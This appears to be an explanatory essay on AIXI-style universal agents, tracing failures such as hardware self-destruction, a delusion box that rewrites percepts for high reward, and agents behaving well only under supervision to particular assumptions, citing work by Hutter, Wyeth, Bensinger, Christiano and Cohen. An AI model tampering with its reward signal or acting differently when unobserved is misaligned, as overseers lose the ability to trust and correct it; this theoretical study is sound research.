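# Which assumption causes which failure in AIXI-style agents: the agent–world boundary, reward read from the senses, or incomputability

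## What does AIXI assume, and how can a failure be traced to one assumption?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment, meaning any environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines sequential decision theory, a method for choosing actions when the probabilities of their results are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a method for assigning those probabilities when they are unknown. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the definition sums over infinitely many programs. It serves as a theoretical standard, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues still treat it as the best understood limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Agents that aim to do well across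 all computable environments are called universal agents.

In thought experiments and proofs, AIXI destroys its own hardware, feeds itself false rewards, misjudges its own death or stops exploring. This strange behaviour is often blamed on AIXI treating itself as standing outside the world, but some of it may come from other assumptions in the definition, such as where the agent reads its reward or the incomputable set of possibilities it considers.

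### The loop and the action rule

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle t, the agent sends out an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to a next action, and an environment is a rule that maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept. AIXI's state is the whole history, so no state ever occurs twice. Most work on learning from reward assumes that some short description of the present contains everything relevant to the future, but AIXI does not.

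In its simplest version, AIXI picks its action in cycle k by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each q is a program of length ℓ(q) bits that reads actions and writes percepts, so it is one hypothesis about how the environment works. The last sum covers every program that outputs exactly the percepts o_1r_1 to o_mr_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m, and it weights each program by 2^{−ℓ(q)}. This excludes programs that contradict the history, and the rest determine how likely each future is. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. The alternating operations to their left form the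 plan. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come back, and each max selects the best action given the earlier percepts. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

Suppose the agent has two buttons, red and blue, and only two programs still fit its history. One is 3 bits long and the other 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Red gives a reward of 4 under both programs. Blue gives 0 under the short program and 10 under the long one. In its final cycle, the agent expects 4 from red and 0.2 × 10 = 2 from blue, so it presses red.

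With three cycles left, the rule picks blue instead. Pressing red throughout yields 12. Pressing blue once reveals which program is true, and the agent can then press the better button for the remaining cycles. It collects 30 if the long program is true and 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 if the short one is, for an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4. The agent experiments here only because the information raises its expected total reward, as the formula has no separate reward for curiosity. If the long program had a probability of 0.02, the same experiment would need at least 33 remaining cycles to be worthwhile.

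### The universal prior

The weight 2^{−ℓ(q)} comes from imagined coin flips. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) follows Solomonoff in defining the universal prior as the probability that a universal Turing machine produces a given output when fair coin flips fill its input tape. The chance that the first ℓ flips match a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^{−ℓ}, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. Simpler explanations therefore start with more weight, but every explanation that a program can express starts with some.

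Another way to write the prior, equal up to a constant factor, is as a weighted mixture of environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here ν(e_{1:t} ‖ a_{1:t}) is the probability that environment ν returns the percepts e_1 to e_t if the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_t. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over the agent's hypothesis class, the environments to which it gives non-zero probability.

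As the history grows, hypotheses that predicted it badly lose weight. If the true environment is in the class, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that this guarantee holds only along the history that the agent's own policy produces. This limit matters for several of the puzzles because the guarantee doesn't cover actions that the agent never takes.

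A program may read an action and then compute forever without writing the next percept. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish (the halting problem), so nobody can exclude all such programs in advance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the programs that define proper probabilities, so a mixture that a program can approximate has to include the defective ones too. The class therefore contains all lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below with ever better guesses, without being able to compute how close each guess is.

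The defective members are semimeasures. An ordinary probability measure splits the probability of a history completely among its possible continuations. A semimeasure may lose some on the way:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at that step.

Wyeth and Hutter give a small environment in which this loss determines the agent's choice. The agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 1/2 probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 would be worth 2 if the interaction never ended, but the probability of receiving each reward is half that of the one before, so it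 is worth only 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The agent therefore prefers action 1. The missing probability here represents a real chance of termination, but in AIXI's mixture it may represent only programs that have stopped producing output, and whether to interpret it as death is disputed.

### Five assumptions in one definition

Hutter's formal model of the loop has a Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's division between mind and matter. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts. Each also has its own work tape. These work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the environment can affect the agent's computation only by sending a percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons,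 and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast such a player with an embedded agent, whose computation is a physical part of the world it acts in. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and its parts can break or change.

Assuming a boundary means assuming both that the world cannot alter the agent's policy and that the agent's hypotheses describe the world without describing the agent. The first can hold without the second. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate actions and percepts together by the same rules. Joint AIXI has beliefs about its own behaviour but, as with AIXI, the world cannot alter its policy.

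The agent's goal is a separate choice. AIXI reads its reward from the percept and maximises the sum. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI, whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and signals from a teacher. He put reward in the percept so that people, as part of the environment, could dictate what counts as good. The theory does not require this kind of goal. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward sum with any continuous utility function over histories, roughly one in which events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference. This allows them to remove reward from the percept entirely. The new goal is still a percept-based utility, since it depends on what the agent senses and does rather than on the state of the world beyond its senses.

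AIXI also assumes a hypothesis class and a prior, which determine which environments the agent considers and how much weight each receives. The class is so large that the resulting agent is incomputable and falls outside it. The weights depend on the choice of the machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A binary code that first separates fruit from vegetables, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. A code with one letter per object gives each 1/3. The weights assigned by two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor. This bound is enough for prediction in the long run, but the constant can be enormous, and an agent that has to act before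 it has enough evidence may never recover from a bad start.

The horizon determines how far ahead the agent counts reward, and with what weights. Hutter calls it the only non-trivial choice left open in the definition. In a sequence of chess games with a reward for each win, an agent that looks one move ahead plays very badly, while one that looks much further than a typical game lasts plays to win. The simplest option is to fix a last cycle m. Another is a discount, which makes later rewards count for less and allows an infinite lifetime. Genewein and colleagues point out that no single trade-off between near and distant reward is correct.

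Finally, AIXI is a Bayes-optimal planner, so it does whatever has the highest expected value under its current beliefs. This doesn't guarantee exploration. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI resolves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly: exploratory actions look valuable while uncertainty is high, and exploration stops once the agent is sufficiently certain. If that certainty is misplaced, the rule doesn't require the agent to explore again. Researchers can add exploration without changing AIXI's other assumptions. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead lets a mentor, a separate policy, take control for exploratory periods. The expected number of exploratory steps among the first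 T grows only on the order of T^{2/3} log T, so their share of the total shrinks.

An agent can also do well across all computable environments without AIXI's method of planning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an agent called AIQI that predicts its future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and prove that it eventually performs within a small margin ε of the optimum.

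### The puzzles and their usual suspects

Hutter drew up an early list of puzzles by asking what would happen if an AIXI robot were released into society. He guessed that the robot would probably not hack its own reward system, because doing so would lead to its death and cut short its long-term reward. He also guessed that it might kill itself if it had been raised to expect heaven, and that immortality could make it lazy. He left open how it would deal with another AIXI. Later writers proved theorems about some of these questions and added new questions. Seven puzzles now recur, and writers tend to blame each on a particular assumption.

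| Puzzle | Predicted behaviour | Assumption usually blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | The agent damages the hardware that runs it | Cartesian boundary |
| False beliefs about death | The agent's estimate of its chance of dying does not match the real danger | Cartesian boundary, or the semimeasures in the hypothesis class |
| Delusion box | The agent uses a device that rewrites its percepts to show high reward | Reward read from percepts |
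| Self-modification | The agent changes its own code, or fails to guard it against change | Cartesian boundary |
| Failure to model equals | The agent has no hypothesis that matches a world containing another AIXI | Incomputable hypothesis class |
| Dogmatic inaction | The agent sticks to one policy because its prior predicts endless punishment for any departure | Prior, together with the lack of guaranteed exploration |
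| Endless postponement | Waiting one more step always looks better than acting now | Horizon |

### A test of attribution

It is easy to blame any one of AIXI's five assumptions for a failure when all five are present, so a better method is to change one and see whether the failure persists. Sunehag and Hutter did something similar for AIXI's strengths. They derived Solomonoff induction from four principles, extended them to AIXI, and examined what is lost without each one. Without rationality, an agent could choose the same short program every time. Without indifference between programs of equal length, it could start from any beliefs. Without consistency over time, it could later change its mind about what those starting beliefs were.

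An assumption is necessary for a failure if removing it while keeping the other four assumptions prevents the failure. It is sufficient if the failure appears even without the other four. If a failure requires both a bad prior and a lack of exploration, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Two assumptions may also each cause the same failure on their own, in which case neither is necessary and fixing only one leaves the failure in place.

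Testing an assumption means replacing it with another, because an agent without AIXI's horizon still needs some horizon, and an agent without AIXI's prior still needs some beliefs. Every result therefore depends on the replacement. If a failure survives a reasonable replacement, the original assumption was not necessary for it. If the failure disappears, the evidence is weaker, because some other feature of the replacement may have prevented it. It is harder to show that an assumption is sufficient for a failure, since few agents in the literature lack four of the five assumptions at once.

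Three agents are useful for comparison with AIXI. One is AIμ, which already knows the true environment, denoted by μ in Hutter's notation. It chooses actions as AIXI does, but uses the true probabilities instead of the sum over programs. In the example with the two buttons, AIμ would press blue every time if the long program were true and red every time if the short one were. It never experiments because it has nothing to learn. Its policy is computable if μ is computable, the lifetime is finite and there are finitely many actions and percepts. AIμ keeps AIXI's agent–world boundary, its reward in the percept and its horizon. A failure that AIμ shares with AIXI cannot be due to ignorance, the universal prior or insufficient exploration.

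Meulemans and colleagues define a Bayes-optimal agent for any countable class of environments. AIXI is the special case in which the class contains every lower semicomputable environment. If the class is instead a short list of computable, proper probability measures, the agent is still uncertain about its environment, but its beliefs are computable and its probabilities sum to one. The agent with the two buttons is an example. Like AIXI, it has a Cartesian boundary between itself and its environment, and it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. If it reproduces one of AIXI's failures, neither incomputability nor the universal class is necessary for that failure.

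AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It uses only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl accepts the program only if there is a proof that its estimates are never too high. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter argues that the resulting agent is more intelligent, by a formal ordering of policies, than any other agent within the same limits. Its computation time is of order t · 2^l, so a limit of just 20 bits multiplies t by about a million.

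AIXItl's computation is finite but still happens outside the environment, so comparing it with AIXI shows what computability changes when the boundary stays in place. The comparison is imperfect because AIXItl also replaces AIXI's planner with a choice among rated programs. An ordinary computer could in principle run AIXItl, but it needs far more time than it allows the programs it considers, so it remains larger than they are.

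## Would AIXI destroy its own hardware, and is the Cartesian boundary to blame?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would each sooner or later let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens". According to the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, his reason was that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. In the comment containing the prediction, Yudkowsky also complained that AIXI's mathematics assumes a forgiving world, where an agent can always recover what it has lost. The first problem concerns the Cartesian boundary, while the second concerns traps, which are situations an agent cannot leave or undo. An agent could have either problem without the other.

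### The anvil argument

Suppose engineers could run AIXI, or something very close to it, on a computer inside a robot with a camera, an arm, and an anvil within reach. Some of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses describe the robot's computer accurately, down to its transistors. But any program that uses the agent's actions receives them on an input tape from outside the world it simulates, so no event in that world can stop them from arriving.

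A more detailed version of the argument starts with a short program P that computes the physics of the robot's world. To serve as one of AIXI's hypotheses, P needs two additions. One writes the agent's actions onto the wires that lead to the robot's arm, replacing the signals P would have computed there. The other reports the signals on the camera's wires as percepts. If the robot drops the anvil on the computer but leaves both sets of wires intact, the hypothesis predicts that actions will still reach the arm and percepts will still come from the camera, so the agent expects to stay in control. In reality the arm stops moving, because the anvil has crushed the computer that was choosing its movements.

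In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) expanded the argument into a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He does not claim to know exactly what AIXI would expect to see after the blow. If it had spent its whole life in a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing it. If it had noticed that grit sometimes collects on its camera lens, it might expect a smashed camera to give it a clearer view. It might also expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body was out of the way.

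The argument also needs a reason for the agent to drop the anvil. AIXI experiments whenever it expects the information to raise its total reward, as in the example with the two buttons. If it sees no danger in the anvil, it expects the experiment to take only a few cycles, so a small chance of discovering something valuable is enough reason to try it. This makes self-destruction plausible but doesn't prove it. Cole Wyeth has pointed out that we can't assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this doesn't prove it would destroy itself. He could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, and when he and Hutter investigated the claim, they found both positive and negative results.

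### Sensors and pain

Xia's first remedy is to give the agent more data. Engineers could attach a scanner that reports the state of each of AIXItl's transistors as a 0 or a 1. The agent would learn how its body works and how its computations correspond to physical events in the machine. Bensinger replies that predicting the scanner's readings is not enough. AIXI's formula always computes future actions from the complete history, so the agent can correctly predict that the scanner will report ruined memory cells and still plan as if it will remember everything.

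Xia then suggests training the agent with pain. A person watches it and lowers its reward a little when it starts to lift the anvil, or raises its reward as it moves away from the rim of a volcano. The agent does not need to understand death if it has learned that certain actions lead to low reward. Engineers could also make small, reversible changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to one fuse so that the agent sees its right arm slow down. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so if approaching eight deadly things has hurt, it should recognise a ninth.

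However, some dangers come without warning. Trainers can keep a robot that cures cancer away from every cliff, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement destroys it. If the agent tampers with its own memory, it may forget both the tampering and the punishment.

Bensinger also argues that the training teaches the agent what its trainers consider deadly rather than what is actually deadly. If the agent expects them to overlook an exotic threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid the threat. It may also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button. A good Bayesian would test what happens when nobody is there, and would find that it can approach the cliff edge without being punished.

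Small punishments may also fail to deter the agent. If it suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, a little pain near the edge will not stop it from jumping. With infinite punishments, hypotheses with minute probabilities could dominate every decision. Bensinger suggests that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, and that fear of it might then dominate everything the agent does.

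Several of these objections apply to any agent trained with rewards, whatever it believes about its hardware. An embedded agent, for example, could also learn to behave well only under supervision. The boundary matters for exotic threats, because an agent that knew its choices depended on a machine would have its own reason to protect that machine, even from dangers its trainers had never thought of. AIXI has to get this reason from the pattern of its rewards.

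Xia then proposes that AIXI could learn to value its body because damage to its motors reduces its influence on future reward. Bensinger answers that AIXI might expect to influence the world in some other way once its body is gone. He compares AIXI to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete destruction of the brain frees it.

### A fatal gamble by an agent that understands death

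The rival explanation is that any agent that learns by trial can make a fatal error in a world with traps. An agent may not learn that a cliff is dangerous until it has fallen, too late to use the knowledge. A correct theory of the agent's own hardware reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. It can stay where it is and earn 0.6 a step, for a total of 6, or it can leap across a gap at the start. With probability p it lands safely and earns 1 a step, for a total of 10. Otherwise it dies and earns nothing. The leap is worth 10p on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward leaps whenever p is greater than 0.6. At p = 0.7, it leaps for an expected reward of 7, despite a 30% chance of dying. The agent models death correctly and accepts the risk because death counts only as lost reward in the sum it maximises.

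If the only change is that the agent expects to go on as before after a failed leap, earning 0.6 a step, much as Bensinger's agent expects to go on seeing the laboratory, the leap seems to be worth 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. This is more than 6 for any p above zero, so the agent leaps even at p = 0.01, where it dies 99 times out of 100. In this example, the false belief about death accounts for every leap when p is below 0.6, while an agent with accurate beliefs would also leap when p is above 0.6.

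A penalty of the size that Bensinger discusses raises the threshold. If the agent believes that it would lose 10 points from a fatal leap, as many as it could still earn, the leap is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). This exceeds 6 only when p is above 0.8. Training by pain can therefore make an agent more cautious, but if the penalty is bounded, the agent will still take the risk when success is likely enough.

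Whether ignorance explains a fatal leap depends on what p represents. If the wind randomly determines whether the leap succeeds, AIμ, which knows the true environment, also leaps when p is above 0.6. If the gap is either always safe or always fatal and p only measures the agent's uncertainty, AIμ knows which it is and never makes a fatal leap. An agent without that knowledge would benefit from a safe test, such as spending one step without reward to watch an identical robot leap. At p = 0.7, it would expect a total reward of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5.4 = 7.92, compared with 7 for leaping immediately.

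Such a test helps only if the agent can apply the result to itself. Bensinger says he can learn about a class of minds that includes his own by watching other people die, suffer brain damage or take drugs. He argues that AIXI cannot make this inference, even from a physically identical twin. One of his readers proposed putting several AIXItl agents in a room with mirrors and letting each read the others' percepts. If an anvil crushed one of them, the rest would see its percepts turn to garbage and might learn to avoid anvils. Another reader objected that destroying one agent does not end the others' percepts, so the survivors only get one more piece of data about the outside world. The agents could still become cautious, because the hypothesis that any machine under an anvil will receive garbage is short, but nobody has proved that AIXItl would reach it.

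### What exploration costs in a world with traps

Most research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They studied agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the best it could expect from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. A trapped agent counts as optimal under both standards, because no other policy would do better from inside the trap.

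Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. They then prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable behaviour in every recurring situation that a program can recognise. It will try each one infinitely often, for as many consecutive steps as one likes.

To see why, suppose the agent tries some behaviour 20 times and then gives it up. Another computable environment matches the true one until the 21st attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history fits both, so it would give up in that environment too and fall short of the best possible reward forever. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment. The agent therefore has to make a 21st attempt, and the same reasoning then requires a 22nd.

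Some of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If a recurring opportunity carries at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. By the theorem, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses all such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary ability before it had no means of destroying itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Three known agents, including one that uses Thompson sampling, try everything in this way even where the No Heaven assumption is false.

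The proof does not depend on the agents having any false belief about their hardware. Destruction could mean, for instance, that all future rewards are zero, and the agents can represent this because their hypotheses include many environments where it happens. Their thorough exploration still leads them to destruction, since avoiding a dangerous action could mean missing a large reward.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has a safe action with reward 1/2 and a doubtful one that may start giving reward 1 at some unknown time, or may never give any. The agent assigns "never" a prior probability of 1/2 and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. On a scale from 0 to 1, trying the doubtful action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, while always playing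 safe has a value of 0.5, so the agent explores. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent plays safe from then on.

This kind of caution could save AIXI from an anvil, but only if AIXI has come to expect a bad outcome from the anvil. Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This makes exploration safer while keeping AIXI's Cartesian boundary, provided the mentor avoids the traps.

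### The replies of Hutter and other AIXI researchers

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He argues that people believed in a soul separate from the body for most of history, and mostly got along fine. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write on a piece of paper. Hutter expects AIXI to form a model of its body in the same way, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

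One objection to the comparison is that people also have pain. Those who cannot feel it injure themselves in ways that resemble the anvil case. Some go blind after poking their own eyes, some die jumping from roofs to impress their friends, and some lose their legs to unnoticed infected sores. The comparison may therefore show only that dualists survive when something else protects their bodies. Wyeth accepts that some equivalent of pain would be wise for AIXI, and notes that engineers could provide it through ordinary sensors without defining in advance what counts as AIXI's body.

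Bensinger also published anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers. One argued that AIXI needs to know only how its actions affect its percepts. For this purpose, death is the same as seeing black and receiving the worst possible reward forever, which AIXI considers possible. AIXI may drop the anvil before learning that it is dangerous, as any learning agent might. The researcher added that adults teach children about danger with rewards and some deception, and that AIXI should be easier to raise than a teenager because it explores no more than is strictly rational.

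Another researcher thought that an AIXI robot would model its body well enough to reason about modifying itself, and that Bensinger's arguments would become interesting only when AIXI was far more intelligent than humans. The remaining researcher was more concerned that Bayesian agents stop exploring, but still expected approximations of AIXI to perform very well in the real world.

These replies make a good case that AIXI could learn from experience to avoid anvils. They do not show that it could infer the danger from knowledge of its own computer, as an embedded agent would. Bensinger's side of the debate distinguishes errors caused by too little data, which a newborn also makes, from errors caused by bad starting beliefs, which AIXI was supposed to avoid.

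The researcher who compared AIXI to a teenager also considered damage to the chip. Suppose that after step 718, choosing action a₁ has the effect of action a₂. AIXI can learn this because it is another computable environment. For example, AIXI believes that it chose to stretch out its left arm, but it sees its right arm move. This assumes that the agent's history contains the action it chose. If the damage also changes the record, the history will contain a choice to move the right arm, followed by the right arm moving, so the agent will have no mismatch to explain.

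### An AIXI that recomputes its own choices

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil problem for some time before they found that they were using different definitions of AIXI. If AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward from the beginning, its actions are determined only for histories that its own choices could produce. The definition leaves open what it does "off-policy", after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. The usual extension takes the recorded actions as given and plans the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. If a surgeon's electrode makes AIXI press the wrong button, AIXI later treats the press like one of the friend's bad moves, so the press itself gives it no evidence about how its environment works.

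In this kind of interference, which he calls action corruption, the agent intends action a_t but the world carries out a different action, a′_t. Under the usual extension, the history records the corrupted action as if the agent had chosen it, so AIXI can study its own brain surgery for years without learning that the surgery changes what it does.

Wyeth's alternative discards the recorded actions and works out what AIXI would have chosen. It first computes the action that AIXI takes with an empty history, then adds the percept that actually followed and computes the next choice, and so on up to the present:

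$$a^*(e)_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big)$$

Here π_AIXI is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and a*(e)_t is the recomputed choice at step t given the percepts e. The subscript "<t" means everything before step t. The off-policy agent combines these recomputed choices with the real percepts, then plans from the resulting history.

In the two-button example, an electrode could make AIXI's finger press blue when AIXI would have pressed red. Its camera then shows the finger on the blue button, and no reward follows. The usual agent records that it pressed blue and got nothing, while the off-policy agent records that it chose red, saw its finger press blue and got nothing. If the mismatch between choice and press happens only when the electrode is on, the off-policy agent's record supports the hypothesis that the electrode changes the effects of its choices.

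Wyeth proves a theorem about how well this works. Let μ be the true environment, and let f give the probability that each intended action comes out as some other action. One can combine the two into a new environment, μ_f, which corrupts each action before responding to it:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

The sum covers every sequence of actions that the world might carry out. The theorem is that the off-policy agent, with its actions corrupted by f in environment μ, receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undamaged AIXI in environment μ_f, so the two agents have the same expected reward. The proof is that the off-policy agent ignores the altered actions, so after the same percepts it makes the same choice as the undamaged AIXI. In both cases f then alters that choice with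 the same probabilities, and μ responds to the result.

A damaged agent in a normal world is thus equivalent to a healthy agent in a world with unreliable controls. If the corruption f is computable, that world, μ_f, is in AIXI's hypothesis class. Wyeth concludes that the off-policy agent handles computable action corruption optimally. This is optimality by AIXI's own standard, so if an undamaged AIXI would fail to explore in μ_f, the off-policy agent would too.

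The step from the theorem to the anvil is informal. Before giving the agent powerful actuators, engineers let it learn about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its brain. The agent finds that its choices fail to take effect when certain circuits are disturbed, and that the disturbances follow the same physical laws as everything else. Once it knows those laws, a hypothesis that extends them to its circuits needs little extra code, so that hypothesis has a high weight. Under this hypothesis, crushing the circuits would corrupt every later action and might permanently leave the agent without reward. The agent therefore has a strong reason to leave the anvil alone, although it still has no hypothesis in which its brain computes its choices.

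The plan depends heavily on the engineers, who have to find tampering that is informative and reversible, make its effects visible to the agent, and keep the agent from harming itself while it learns. They also need a very good approximation of AIXI. Wyeth thinks the usual version may eventually destroy itself and the off-policy version would probably avoid this, but he has not proved that a physical approximation would avoid it.

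An approximation also makes choices that a better approximation would not. After an upgrade, it might recompute its past choices, find that its earlier actions were poor and conclude that something had corrupted them. It might then seek more computing power to reduce the corruption. Wyeth suspects that this could happen under some approximation methods but has been unable to prove it. The theorem also covers only corrupted actions. It assumes that the agent has an intact record of its percepts and recomputes its choices correctly, so it does not cover Bensinger's case of tampering that erases the memory of the tampering.

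### Could AIXI conclude that its actions have no effect?

In the anvil argument, AIXI understands too little about its place in the physical world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worried in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) that an approximation of AIXI might instead learn physics so well that it stopped believing its actions had any influence. He imagined an agent protected from anvils by an indestructible box, with one wire carrying its percepts in and another carrying its actions out. The universe outside follows simple laws that the agent can discover.

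Two hypotheses then fit everything the agent has seen. In Model 1, the universe follows physical law except that the agent's actions determine the signals on the output wire. In Model 2, the universe follows physical law throughout, and the agent's actions have no separate role. Model 2 makes the same predictions because the universe contains the agent's computer, which produces the same signals. But Model 1 needs extra code to locate the output wire and set its signals. Christiano guesses that this takes at least 10,000 bits, which would give Model 2 at least 2^10,000 times as much starting weight.

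Under Model 2, every action leads to the same reward, so however probable the model is, it adds the same amount to the value of each action and cannot affect the choice. Christiano argues that stranger hypotheses, rather than Model 1, then determine what the agent does. In his Model 3, the agent's actions have no effect unless it outputs one particular string of 19 binary digits, which brings a large reward. If that rule took 500 bits to describe, Model 3 would still outweigh Model 1 by a factor of about 2^9,500. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and move on to another hypothesis with a different string. There are more than 500,000 strings of that length alone. Christiano does not expect the agent to follow exactly this routine, but he expects its behaviour to be similarly arbitrary.

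Christiano considers one way an approximation might avoid the problem. An agent cannot fully simulate a universe that contains itself, so it can check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the output wire. It can easily check Model 1's predictions, so it may come to trust Model 1 more. Christiano thinks it would be fragile to rely on the agent failing to realise something. An agent that could observe its own hardware would see the causes of its output signals and lose most of its reason to prefer Model 1. Xia's scanner, which was supposed to help with the anvil, could therefore make this problem worse.

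Wyeth gives two answers. The first is that AIXI's hypotheses receive actions as input, so a program needs no bits to explain them. As long as the agent sees its body doing what it chose, its choice fully explains the movement, and he considers this explanation strictly simpler than any physical one. A hypothesis like Model 2 has to predict the actions from physics, which is difficult when the computer producing them is as complex as the agent. For exact AIXI, no program can do this in general, because AIXI's choices are incomputable.

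The strength of this answer depends on how well physics predicts the agent's actions. Suppose Model 2 gives each action the agent observes a probability of 0.9, while Model 1 predicts it with certainty. Model 2 then loses about 0.15 bits per action, which uses up its 10,000-bit lead after roughly 66,000 actions. If Model 2 instead predicts every action perfectly, as Christiano assumes, it never loses the lead. Model 1 receives the actions as input, so it doesn't have to compute them, but it still has to specify which wire they control.

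Wyeth also answers that hypotheses in which actions do not matter should cancel out of the agent's calculations. Christiano agrees about Model 2 but disagrees about hypotheses like Model 3. One of Christiano's readers argued that each of these has a counterpart of equal length in which the same string brings a punishment instead of a reward, so the two cancel. Christiano considers it extremely unlikely that all the strange hypotheses would balance, while Wyeth considers it the natural expectation. Neither has a proof, but an exact balance would be surprising, since the shortest programs for a reward and for the matching punishment need not have the same length.

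The despair argument, if it is right, depends on the Cartesian boundary as well as on the prior. The agent evaluates an action by changing the input to each hypothesis. Model 2 describes the world correctly but does not use that input, so the agent finds no connection between its choice and the computer making it. Some variants of AIXI, including joint AIXI, predict actions and percepts together and have to plan differently.

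### What belongs to the boundary and what belongs to traps

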